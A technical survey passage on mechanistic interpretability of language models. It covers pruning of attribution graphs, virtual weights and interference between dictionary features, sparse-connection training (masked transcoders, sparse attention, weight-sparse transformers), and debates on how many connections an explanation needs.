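Studies that use the same algorithm often choose different settings. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses the circuit-tracer library and keeps 80 per cent of node influence and 95 per cent of edge influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) keeps 80 and 98 per cent, but first restricts the graph to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) keeps 95 per cent of node influence, which typically reduces a graph from between 600 and 5,000 features to between 200 and 700.

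| Source | What the nodes are | What the threshold applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | CLT features at each token | Share of influence across the whole graph |
| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Transcoder features at each token | The same, after a limit of 7,500 features |
| Mazur and colleagues | Transcoder features merged across positions | Share of influence within each stream |
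| *SCAN* | Nodes of an attribution graph | Share of influence on each target |
| Tan and colleagues | Whole hidden states | Edge size, or share for each pair of layers |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE features and errors | Estimated effect on the output |

A pruning percentage also depends on the graph it starts from. When Mazur and colleagues raised the limit on computed nodes from 500 to 1,500 for a set of 30 features, the average pruned graph grew from 317 nodes to 652 with the same pruning thresholds. The larger graphs were only slightly better at predicting the effects of removing features from the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.69 instead of 0.66.

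Reduction factors have the same problem. Merging positions had already made these image-model graphs much smaller before pruning cut the number of nodes by a further factor of about 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues report a factor of 10 from pruning. From the initial image graphs to the pruned ones, the median number of nodes fell by a factor of about 33.

Fixed cut-offs have units, so cut-offs on different quantities can't be compared directly. The 0.1 that Marks and colleagues used is a change in a difference of log probabilities, while the 0.001 in *DifFRACT* is a contribution to a feature's preactivation, which depends on how the dictionary scales that feature.

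The scores also differ, even when they share a name. For Ameisen and colleagues, completeness should be close to 1, whereas Marks and colleagues use the word for the performance that remains after removing the circuit from the model, which should ideally be 0. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* counts only edges from features that already belong to a labelled group, so even an interpretable feature lowers the score if it has no group.

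In practice, people read only part of the pruned graph. Mazur and colleagues built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, though pruning usually left several hundred. Ameisen and colleagues explore their pruned graphs in an interactive viewer. They don't score their simplified diagrams, because these often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect that an arithmetic prompt is a maths problem.

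## Weights between features across all inputs

An attribution graph explains a single prompt, so learning how a feature behaves in general would take many graphs. Virtual weights may offer a shortcut, because they depend only on the dictionary and are the same for every prompt. The full table of these weights is dense, but most of its entries connect features that are rarely or never active on the same token.

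### Nearly every pair has a weight

For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the virtual weight from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is

$$V_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell},\; W_{\text{enc},t}^{\ell_t} \Big\rangle$$

A feature in layer 3 contributes the two vectors it writes at layers 3 and 4 to a target in layer 5, and seven vectors to a target in layer 10.

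The weight is zero only if this sum is exactly at right angles to the target's encoder vector. Nothing in training optimizes for that, and even random directions overlap a little when many features share the space. Only pairs in the same layer have no virtual weight, because neither feature's output feeds into the other's input.

The largest dictionary for Anthropic's 18-layer model has 10 million features across 17 layers, which gives about 47 trillion pairs of features in different layers. At four bytes each, their weights would take up about 190 terabytes. But with an L0 of 88, the average feature is active on only about nine tokens in a million. If two such features were active independently, they would both be active on about one token in 13 billion. The researchers trained the dictionary on less than a quarter of that many tokens.

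Ameisen and colleagues checked how many virtual weights connect features that are ever active on the same token. They took 1,000 features that appeared in pruned graphs for addition prompts and examined all their connections on about 150 million tokens. Among the smallest weights, often fewer than one in ten connected features that were ever active together. Even among the top millionth of weights, a significant proportion of the positive ones connected features that were never active together.

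It is unsurprising that rare features are never active together in 150 million tokens. But an average source feature would be active about 1,300 times in that sample, and if a large positive weight were enough to activate the target feature, the two should have been active together on some of those tokens. Ameisen and colleagues think the result suggests interference but doesn't prove it, since the sample could have missed the texts in which a connection matters.

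### A feature that promotes the names of games

One feature in the 18-layer model makes the model more likely to say the name of a game. Its largest virtual weights connect it to another "say a game name" feature and to one for ultimate frisbee. Many of its other virtual weights connect it to features that are hard to interpret or have no clear relation to games.

When Ameisen and colleagues reordered the list using data on which features are active together, many more of the top connections made sense. The second game feature and the frisbee feature stayed near the top, while many unrelated features dropped out. This suggests that the virtual weights contained useful information that interference had hidden. But features about games tend to be active in the same texts, so the new list might look sensible even if the weights contributed little.

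### Correcting for joint activation

The simpler of their two corrections is the expected residual attribution (ERA), which Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed:

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{s \to t} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\;V_{s \to t}$$

The average $\mathbb{E}$ covers all tokens in a large sample of text, and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average attribution from $s$ to $t$ along the direct path, counting tokens where the target is inactive as zero.

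Small activations often occur in contexts unrelated to a feature's main meaning. The target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) reduces their effect by giving each token a weight proportional to the target's activation:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s \to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{s \to t}$$

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 tokens, a target has an activation of 9 on ten tokens, 0.1 on another hundred, and zero on the rest. Its activations add up to 100, and 90 of that comes from the ten strong tokens. The table shows five invented sources.

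| Source | When it is active | Raw weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | Only when the target is inactive | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Related | At 1 on the ten strong tokens | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.27 |
| Weakly related | At 1 on the hundred weak tokens | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Always active | At 20 on every token | 0.02 | 0.044 | 0.4 |
| Inhibitor | On 50 tokens, where it keeps the target inactive | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |

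The unrelated feature has the largest positive raw weight, but both corrections, ERA and TWERA, reduce that weight to zero. The related and weakly related features have the same raw weight. The weakly related feature is active on more tokens, so ERA gives it ten times the weight of the related one. TWERA instead gives the related feature nine times the weight of the weakly related one.

### Small weights that rise to the top

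The always-active feature has the smallest raw weight but the highest TWERA. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues also found that many extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. The correction therefore removes large interference weights and also changes which of the other connections look important. *Circuit Insights* (2025) argues that TWERA is less reliable as a weight-based method because it can differ greatly from the original weights and depends on the texts used to measure joint activation.

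A small weight that rises in this way isn't necessarily an error. The always-active feature supplies 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 whenever the target is active, more than the 0.3 from the related feature. Its raw weight may be small only because the dictionary gives it large activations. But it supplies the same 0.4 on every other token, so it works like a constant added to the target's bias and doesn't help explain why the target is active on some tokens and not others. TWERA doesn't separate constant contributions from informative ones.

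Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, tested whether combining weights with joint activation finds features that matter. They trained CLTs on three vision models and multiplied each virtual weight by how often its two features were active together. For each of 50 image classes, they chose the ten earlier features with the highest scores, replaced their activations with averages, and measured how often the model still classified the images correctly. For comparison, they also chose features in three other ways: at random, by raw weight alone, and by joint activation alone.

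| Model's training | No change | Random | Raw weight | Joint activation | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Images without labels (DINO) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Images with class labels (ViT) | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

Joint activation alone did slightly worse than the raw weights, and combining the two did better than either alone in all three models, so the weights add information that the statistics lack. The advantage is small for DINO, though, and replacing random features raised CLIP's accuracy by 0.06, so differences of that size may be noise. Because the test replaces whole features, it shows that the chosen features matter, but not that they matter through the connections used to choose them.

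### Features that silence others

The inhibitor's score of zero is a more serious problem. A feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active with it, so its effect disappears from any average over joint activations. A perfect inhibitor therefore gets the same score as an unrelated feature. In the sample of 1,000 features, large negative weights also tended to connect features that were never active together, which could indicate either interference or successful inhibition.

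*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that depends heavily on inhibition. It is strongly active only on line breaks, mostly in lists of declarations in code. On other whitespace tokens in code, the feature receives a similar amount of input through attention, but those tokens have strong negative weights into it, so it usually stays inactive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, and they are misleading because the direct input from position and the input from position through attention largely cancel out, leaving a nearly constant amount.

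To capture inhibition, the note calculates what the target's activation would have been without the source. Suppose an inhibitor supplies −3 and the target's total input is −1. Without the inhibitor, the input would be 2. If 2 is above the target's threshold, the inhibitor is credited with lowering the activation from 2 to 0. ERA and TWERA would give it no credit on that token because the target is inactive.

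This calculation has to include inactive targets, so it takes a lot of compute for large dictionaries. The tiny model's transcoder has 4,096 features, but in a dictionary of 10 million, a single active feature could be inhibiting any of millions of later ones.

### Statistical dependence without weights

An informal experiment also built a graph from activations alone, using a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with about 131,000 features on one layer of Gemma 2 27B. For each feature, the experimenter selected other features whose activations correlated with it, then used LASSO to predict its activation from theirs. LASSO is a form of regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. An edge between two features stayed in the graph only if each helped to predict the other.

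The experimenter repeated this on 30 samples of text and compared the results with shuffled data. About 57,000 edges appeared in at least two samples, while about 2,000 would be expected by chance, and 302 appeared in all 30. Some small groups in the most stable graph were easy to recognise, such as one for possessive pronouns and another for forms of "to be". The strength of an edge was only weakly related to the cosine similarity of its features, so the graph didn't just reproduce overlaps between directions.

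The graph is very sparse, with 57,000 edges out of about 8.6 billion possible pairs. But the selection step and the LASSO penalty both remove edges, so this sparsity is weak evidence of how sparse the model's own connections are.

The edges also don't represent steps in a computation. The encoder computes all the features in parallel from the same vector, so one can't activate another. Two features may be active together because something in an earlier layer activates both. The regression can't adjust for this common cause, because it includes only features from one layer.

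Two features can also be computationally connected without being statistically dependent. The always-active feature in the earlier table contributes to every activation of the target, but because its activation never changes, a regression can't use it to predict when the target will be active.

### Addition as a smaller world

Another way to leave out irrelevant pairs is to study only the features active on one task. Ameisen and colleagues used 10,000 prompts such as "calc: 36+59=", covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and kept the features active on at least ten of them. Their interactive graph for the 18-layer model has 2,931 features, which leaves about 4 million possible pairs instead of 47 trillion.

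Most of the remaining edges made sense even without a correction for joint activation. Some features detect one of the two numbers and feed into features for combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These combination features promote features for the sum's last digit or approximate size.

The features for combinations are necessary because a feature can only add up its inputs and apply a threshold. Suppose a feature received input directly from the two numbers and was active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The problems 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so together they would give the feature the same total input. The feature would then be active on at least one of them, although neither adds up to 5. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore needs separate connections from several combinations.

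Much of the density in the full table therefore doesn't complicate explanations of addition. A large weight from a feature for Hebrew text can't affect a sum if that feature is inactive. But restricting the task removes irrelevant features without making the relevant ones less connected. Each of the 2,931 features still has virtual weights with about 2,760 others on average, so the edges can be interpretable even when there are many of them.

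Addition is also an unusually easy case, because the researchers could plot each feature's activation on all 10,000 problems. When they relied on examples from ordinary text, they thought a feature for "6 + 9" detected sums ending in 5. So the edges may be easier to interpret partly because the features have more accurate descriptions.

The addition graph also covers only direct paths within a token. Information about the two numbers reaches the "=" token through attention, which virtual weights leave out. Outside arithmetic, Ameisen and colleagues found some connections that made sense, such as features for specific kinds of harm feeding into features for harmful requests. But they found most connections across inputs hard to understand. Interference and the missing attention paths are both likely reasons.

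### How much density is left without interference?

Removing interference requires a definition of it, and Olah and colleagues consider two. Under the first, interference is the difference between a model's weights and the weights it would have with enough room for every feature. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't make predictions worse. In one of their toy models, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them.

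*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* applies the second definition to the one-layer transformer that completes "ACETYLCHOLINE". A weight's helpfulness, the average increase in loss when it is removed, is expensive to compute for most kinds of weight, so the note also uses a cheaper measure, effectiveness, which estimates how much the weight changes the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, the effectiveness is

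$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the source's activation and $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. With an activation of 1, a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores about 0.0002. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.08, or 400 times as much, because changing the score of a very unlikely token has almost no effect on the prediction.

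In this model, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The weight can only make predictions worse, but its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN", which promote plausible continuations in capital letters.

Raw weights are sometimes less misleading. A feature for Chinese text has its largest weights to the Chinese full stop and to fragments of Chinese characters, which are helpful. Sorting by effectiveness doesn't always solve the problem. For a feature that responds to the ends of French words, it moved irrelevant Arabic fragments down the list but left some of the most harmful weights among the helpful ones.

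The note then removes the least effective of the model's 331 million virtual weights and measures the loss on new text. The full model's loss is 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms).

| Share of weights kept | Number kept | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.011 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Removing most of the virtual weights therefore made predictions slightly worse, but it still left tens of millions of them for a model with only 2.9 million parameters. Keeping just 1 per cent, about as many weights as the model has parameters, made predictions much worse.

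A better way of choosing weights might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent were helpful on average, and tens of per cent were still helpful when counting only the statistically clear cases. But about 2.4 per cent of weights accounted for 90 per cent of the total helpfulness, and 13.6 per cent accounted for 99 per cent. In the full model, those shares would be about 8 million and 45 million weights. These figures assume that the effects of single weights add up when many are removed together, which may not be true.

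The percentages could be quite different in a larger model, since this one has a single layer and only 256 dimensions in its residual stream. But removing interference didn't make this model's table sparse. Other researchers instead train dictionaries with a fixed mask that allows only some virtual weights.

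## Dictionaries and models trained to have few connections

The penalty in Jacobian SAEs shrinks connections but rarely makes them exactly zero. Other training methods remove connections completely by switching off virtual weights between features, links between tokens, or most of the weights in the model itself.

If a system with few connections works as well as a dense one, the extra connections were unnecessary. Worse performance means either that the missing connections were useful or that training failed to find a good sparse solution.

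### A mask on the virtual weights

An informal experiment on Pythia-70m trained cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) together with SAEs for the outputs of the attention layers. The experimenter gave every virtual weight a switch $M$ that is either 0 or 1. Leaving out biases and the details of attention, each feature's activation is then

$$\tilde{a}_t = \sigma\Big(\sum_{s} M_{s \to t}\,V_{s \to t}\,\tilde{a}_s\Big)$$

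The switches are the same for every input, so two features are either always connected or never connected, and nobody has to choose a cutoff. This requirement is stricter than the one in Jacobian SAEs, where a feature can have a different set of strong inputs on each token.

Training has to learn which switches to turn on, but a step between 0 and 1 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. The experimenter therefore stored a soft value between 0 and 1 for each switch and turned the switch on if the value was above 0.5. The dictionaries ran with the hard switches, while the gradient calculation used the soft values, a method called a straight-through estimator. For example, a connection whose switch has a soft value of 0.6 works at full strength. If that connection hardly helps reconstruction, a penalty gradually lowers the soft value, and the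 connection turns off once the value drops below 0.5.

Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary pass, they read the model's true activations. In the sparse pass, features receive only a direct, unmasked input from the token embeddings and input from earlier features whose switches are on. The sparse pass reuses the original model's attention patterns and rescaling factors, as an attribution graph does.

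The loss is a weighted sum of four terms:

$$L = \alpha_1 L_{\text{recon}} + \alpha_2 \tilde{L}_{\text{recon}} + \alpha_3 L_{\text{faithful}} + \alpha_4 L_{\text{mask}}$$

$L_{\text{recon}}$ and $\tilde{L}_{\text{recon}}$ are the reconstruction errors of the ordinary and sparse passes. $L_{\text{faithful}}$ is meant to keep the sparse connections close to the original model's circuits, and $L_{\text{mask}}$ penalises switches that are on. The sparse pass alone would be hard to train because errors in early layers corrupt the inputs of later ones. It might also learn to reproduce the model's activations by a different mechanism. The ordinary pass limits both problems because each dictionary in it takes its input directly from the model.

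The experimenter varied the penalty on the switches to get dictionaries with different values of $C$, the median number of connections per live feature. A feature counted as live if it was active at least once in about a million test tokens. Removing connections increased the reconstruction error. But even with every switch on, the error was well above that of ordinary dictionaries, because the sparse pass leaves out the error corrections that attribution graphs include.

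Many features also died, meaning they were never active. About as many died in the ordinary pass as in standard dictionaries trained for comparison, which suggests a basic problem with the training setup. Even more died in the sparse pass. The rise in error at low $C$ therefore doesn't show how many connections the model needs, since better-trained dictionaries might need fewer.

The experimenter inspected 12 features from a run with $C$ of about 100. Most had a recognisable pattern, such as capitalised words after "of" or function definitions in code, and many of their connections made sense too. One feature had 169 connections across all inputs, and another had no visible pattern.

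The experimenter considered the results largely inconclusive and doubted that the connections would give much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary dictionaries, but had not compared the two. The experimenter expected clear gains only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature. Feature splitting also remained a problem, because a mask can't merge many specific features into the general one that a later feature needs.

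The method would be hard to scale, since every pair of features needs a switch. Anthropic's dictionary of 10 million features would need about 47 trillion. The experimenter suggested using data on joint activation to choose perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature, which would reduce the number of switches to 10 billion. But, like other methods based on joint activation, this could miss inhibitors.

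### Attention with most links switched off

Even when features have few connections, an edge between two tokens can pass through dozens of attention heads. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of heads involved by retraining existing models.

An attention head compares a query vector $q_i$ from the token that attends with a key vector $k_j$ from each token it could attend to. Standard attention turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and every available token gets at least a little. Draye and colleagues added a gate $Z_{ij}$ for each pair of tokens, which is randomly 0 or 1 with a probability that depends on the same two vectors:

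$$Z_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j Z_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the standard attention weight, and $v_j$ is the vector that the head can copy from token $j$. If the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and only the first gate is open, the head copies 0.7 times the first token's vector and nothing from the others. The remaining weights are not rescaled to sum to 1, so a head can also close all its gates and contribute nothing.

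Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss at or below a target. The penalty on open gates rises automatically when the loss is below the target and falls when the loss is above it. Researchers therefore choose a target loss instead of a fixed penalty.

For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the researchers allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50. For OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, they allowed a rise from 2.25 to 2.29. These increases raise perplexity by about 2 and 4 per cent. On average, only 0.22 per cent of attention links in GPT-2 and 0.44 per cent in OLMo remained active. In a 64-token text, each head has 2,080 possible links from a token to itself or an earlier one, so 0.22 per cent is fewer than five links per head.

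The circuits for specific tasks also became smaller. In one test, GPT-2 had to continue a repeated string of letters. Nine heads accounted for 90 per cent of the sparse model's preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across the tasks for both models, the sparse versions needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links.

To study connections between features, Draye and colleagues trained CLTs on both versions of GPT-2. They pruned the attribution graphs to keep 80 per cent of node influence and 95 per cent of edge influence, and then asked which attention components carried each remaining edge. They measured a component's contribution as the amount of attribution lost when they blocked it:

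$$A_{s \to t}(h) = A_{s \to t} - A_{s \to t}^{\text{without } h}$$

In ten pruned graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90 per cent of these contributions. These figures measure how many pairs and heads carry each edge. Draye and colleagues don't compare the numbers of nodes or edges in the two models' graphs, so the experiment doesn't show how much smaller the graphs became at the same thresholds.

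One graph, for the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", had 459 features before pruning and 82 afterwards. In the sparse model, five heads carried 80 per cent of the influence from features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. With only five heads, the researchers could also trace why each one attended to "large". Features for "large" and "opposite" shaped the keys, and features for text in quotation marks shaped the queries. Because closed gates contribute exactly zero, calculating a whole graph took minutes instead of hours.

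Closing gates can remove an edge between features on different tokens if it blocks every path between them. Features on the same token remain connected through the residual stream, and this training does not discourage small virtual weights between them. Sparse attention therefore addresses only part of the density in an attribution graph.

### Models with most weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied sparsity to the whole model in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of nonzero weights fell gradually from 100 per cent to its target, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

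A neuron that reads from a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions normally has 2,048 input weights. If only one weight in a thousand were nonzero, it would have about two, but the researchers tried to leave every neuron at least four so that fewer neurons would die. They also limited activations, so that about a quarter were nonzero in most places in the model.

In a model trained to have few connections, the features are the model's own neurons and channels, so the analysis doesn't need a dictionary. According to *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, an online note, the main advantage is that the interactions are certain to be sparse and to include no interference weights.

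To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues gave each node a switch and trained the switches with a straight-through estimator, much like the masked CLTs. A node was a single neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. They trained the switches to keep as few nodes as possible while doing the task with a loss of 0.15, with all other nodes held at their average activations. The edges were the nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. One set of switches covered every prompt for the task, whereas an attribution graph is specific to one prompt.

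Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. On average, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, when both circuits performed the tasks equally well. Removing the circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance.

The comparison uses neurons and individual channels as units in both models, so the factor of 16 doesn't show how a sparse model compares with a dense model described in terms of dictionary features.

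One of the smallest circuits, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, determines whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. An early MLP produces one signal for any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

The quotation mark circuit's four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them. In a circuit for counting nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges, and parts that the researchers simplified away have another 1,217. The researchers thought it might be possible to understand the quotation mark circuit without knowing the task in advance, but expected this to be difficult for the bracket circuit. So even when almost all weights are zero, a component can have far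 more connections than one task uses.

Gao and colleagues used the bracket circuit to predict two mistakes that the unpruned model would make. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If the unpruned model does the same, an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment should make a flat list look nested, and a very long nested list should look flat because its length dilutes the average. The model made both mistakes in their tests.

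With the total number of parameters fixed, reducing the number of nonzero weights made a model's circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made circuits smaller and predictions better. But sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time.

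Gao and colleagues doubt that models trained to have few connections will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They also had difficulty keeping their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still lists this limit as a challenge.

### Whether the small circuits match the model

The zero weights in a weight-sparse model are known exactly, but the measured size of a task's circuit depends on the pruning method. A later post, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, describes an attempt to repeat the results with two-layer models trained on simple stories. For two tasks that involved choosing a pronoun, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. For a task of choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three sparse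 models did, and the difference was smaller.

The post's author then checked whether the circuits worked the same way as the full models. One test used a nonsensical task, in which the correct continuation was "is" after sentences about a man and "when" after sentences about a woman. Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy. A circuit for the real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. Good performance with few nodes is therefore weak evidence that the model itself uses the circuit.

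Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. On new sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was right 81 per cent of the time, so it must have relied mostly on the first name. Pruning reached its target loss in 77 of 100 runs, but many of the resulting circuits were almost always wrong on the new sentences.

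The post's author set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Setting them to zero usually gave smaller circuits, but the author later thought that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. The author regards the results as evidence against the pruning method rather than against weight-sparse training. The factor of 16 is still uncertain, because nobody has shown that it holds with a pruning method that avoids these problems.

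In the comments, one reader suggested a stricter test. After pruning has chosen the nodes to keep, an adversary chooses which of the others to remove to make performance as bad as possible. A circuit that depends on removed nodes cancelling one another out would fail this test.

### Explaining one weight at a time

Researchers can also test a weight-sparse model by examining individual connections, without choosing a task first. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short programs to identify those places from the surrounding words.

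Each program was scored by restoring the weight only at the positions the program selected. For the program to pass, this had to recover at least 75 per cent of the accuracy lost by removing the weight, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to recover no more than 25 per cent. The program could select at most half of all positions, since otherwise it could pass by selecting nearly all of them. To meet the stricter "robust" standard, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

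| Model | Passed on the original text | Robust on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights, so the zeros don't inflate the results for sparse models. Sparse models also have more weights with large individual effects, and those weights are easier to test. But sparse models still did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size.

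Having few connections makes individual connections easier to explain, but even in the best model, 85 per cent of nonzero weights failed the robust test. Some may have effects too small to measure, and others may matter in too many kinds of text to describe briefly. A weight could also pass without anyone knowing what it computes, because the test covers only when the weight matters.

### A sparser description or a different model

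Jacobian SAEs and masked CLTs leave the language model unchanged, so if they succeed, they show that its existing computation has a description with few connections. So far, Jacobian SAEs have provided partial evidence of this for single MLPs, and masked CLTs are too inaccurate to show whether this is true of a whole model.

Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that a circuit matches the model's actual computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a toy model of Boolean logic with known circuits. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same results.

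Training a model to have sparse attention or sparse weights can instead produce a different model with fewer connections. When Draye and colleagues compared their sparse GPT-2 with the original, the two models shared only about 40 to 50 per cent of the most important heads for two tasks. Individual attention links overlapped by 5 to 10 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for randomly matched heads. The researchers expected this because they aimed to reorganise the computation into something simpler. But it means a circuit in the sparse model may not explain how the original model does the same task.

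The two kinds of sparse model also suggest different causes of density. One or two weeks of retraining on a single graphics processor closed more than 99 per cent of attention links and raised the loss only slightly. Most of those links were therefore unnecessary for predicting text about as well as before, but nothing in ordinary training favoured removing them.

Setting most weights to zero required far more computing resources, which suggests that dense weights let a model fit more computation into the same number of parameters. But the increase is also due to hardware designed for dense calculations and a training method that leaves many neurons dead, so it doesn't measure how many connections the computation itself requires.

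Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two kinds of evidence by training a weight-sparse model alongside an existing dense one. At each layer, small learned maps called bridges translate the activations of either model into those of the other. They trained for accurate translations and for predictions that remain good when the calculation starts in one model and finishes in the other.

They then changed one channel of the sparse model and used a bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. When they changed a channel for quotation mark type from "double" to "single", the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A similar change to a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

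The researchers call these results preliminary. They chose both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. The changes show that the two models represent some of the same information in ways that a bridge can translate, but not that their connections match. The dense model might compute the type of quotation mark from many small inputs, while the sparse model uses only a few.

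## What many small connections mean for an explanation

Dictionaries with few connections still cover only one layer or reconstruct the model poorly, and models trained to have few connections may not work like ordinary ones. An explanation of an ordinary language model therefore has to deal with many small connections. Researchers disagree about whether that makes the explanation worse.

### Does an explanation need few connections?

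Farnik and colleagues argue that understanding what an MLP computes takes more than readable features. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so that a person can say which inputs it came from. They think a person learns less from a transcoder feature, because it shows only that the MLP does some computation related to a concept.

Their argument is strongest when inputs interact. Five on-or-off features have 32 combinations, which fit in a short table. Thirty-two such features, the number active on one token in their dictionaries, have about 4.3 billion combinations. Inputs that add up are much easier to handle, since each needs only one number. Farnik and colleagues found near-linear functions, which suggests that many connections add up this way, though they varied only one input at a time.

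In *Alex Gibson's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, Gibson sees no reason to think that a model uses only a sparse set of components on a given input. If it uses many, a faithful explanation has to be long. It could be correct that every attention head of GPT-2 Small contributes to an output, and a method that returns only five heads could give a short answer without explaining the output.

A reader replied that the known ways of fitting more computations into a layer than it has neurons work only if few of those computations are in use at once. But a small fraction of the computations can still be a large number. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons. If it had ten times as many computations as neurons and used 1 per cent of them on each input, about 3,700 would be in use. That might be sparse enough for superposition to work and still be far too many for a person to read.

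Merging components doesn't always solve this. If ten components can each independently be in one of four states, a dictionary with one feature for every combined state needs $4^{10}$ features, or about a million.

Gibson also questions what a feature's label explains. People often label a neuron with the concept it responds to and treat its activation as the strength of that concept. The same description would fit if someone distorted the activations between their minimum and maximum but kept their order. If that distortion changes the model's behaviour, the description is incomplete.

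Sums of many moderate activations are especially sensitive to changes in activation size that labels don't capture. Suppose that a later feature needs a total input above 2 to turn on, and five sources with activations between 0 and 1 each supply 0.5. Squaring the activations leaves every label the same but lowers the total from 2.5 to 1.25, so the later feature turns off. A reader would need to know the size of each source's contribution as well as its label.

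An explanation with few parts can still be hard to understand if the parts are complex. In episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (2025), the researcher Lee Sharkey describes a method that splits a network's parameters into components and uses as few as possible on each input. A single component containing the whole network would meet that requirement without explaining anything, so the method also requires each component to be simple.

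*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes the broader standard that a better understanding of a model should allow a shorter proof that the model performs well. By this standard, many connections count against an explanation if they lengthen the proof or weaken its conclusion, but a thousand connections that follow one rule might do neither.

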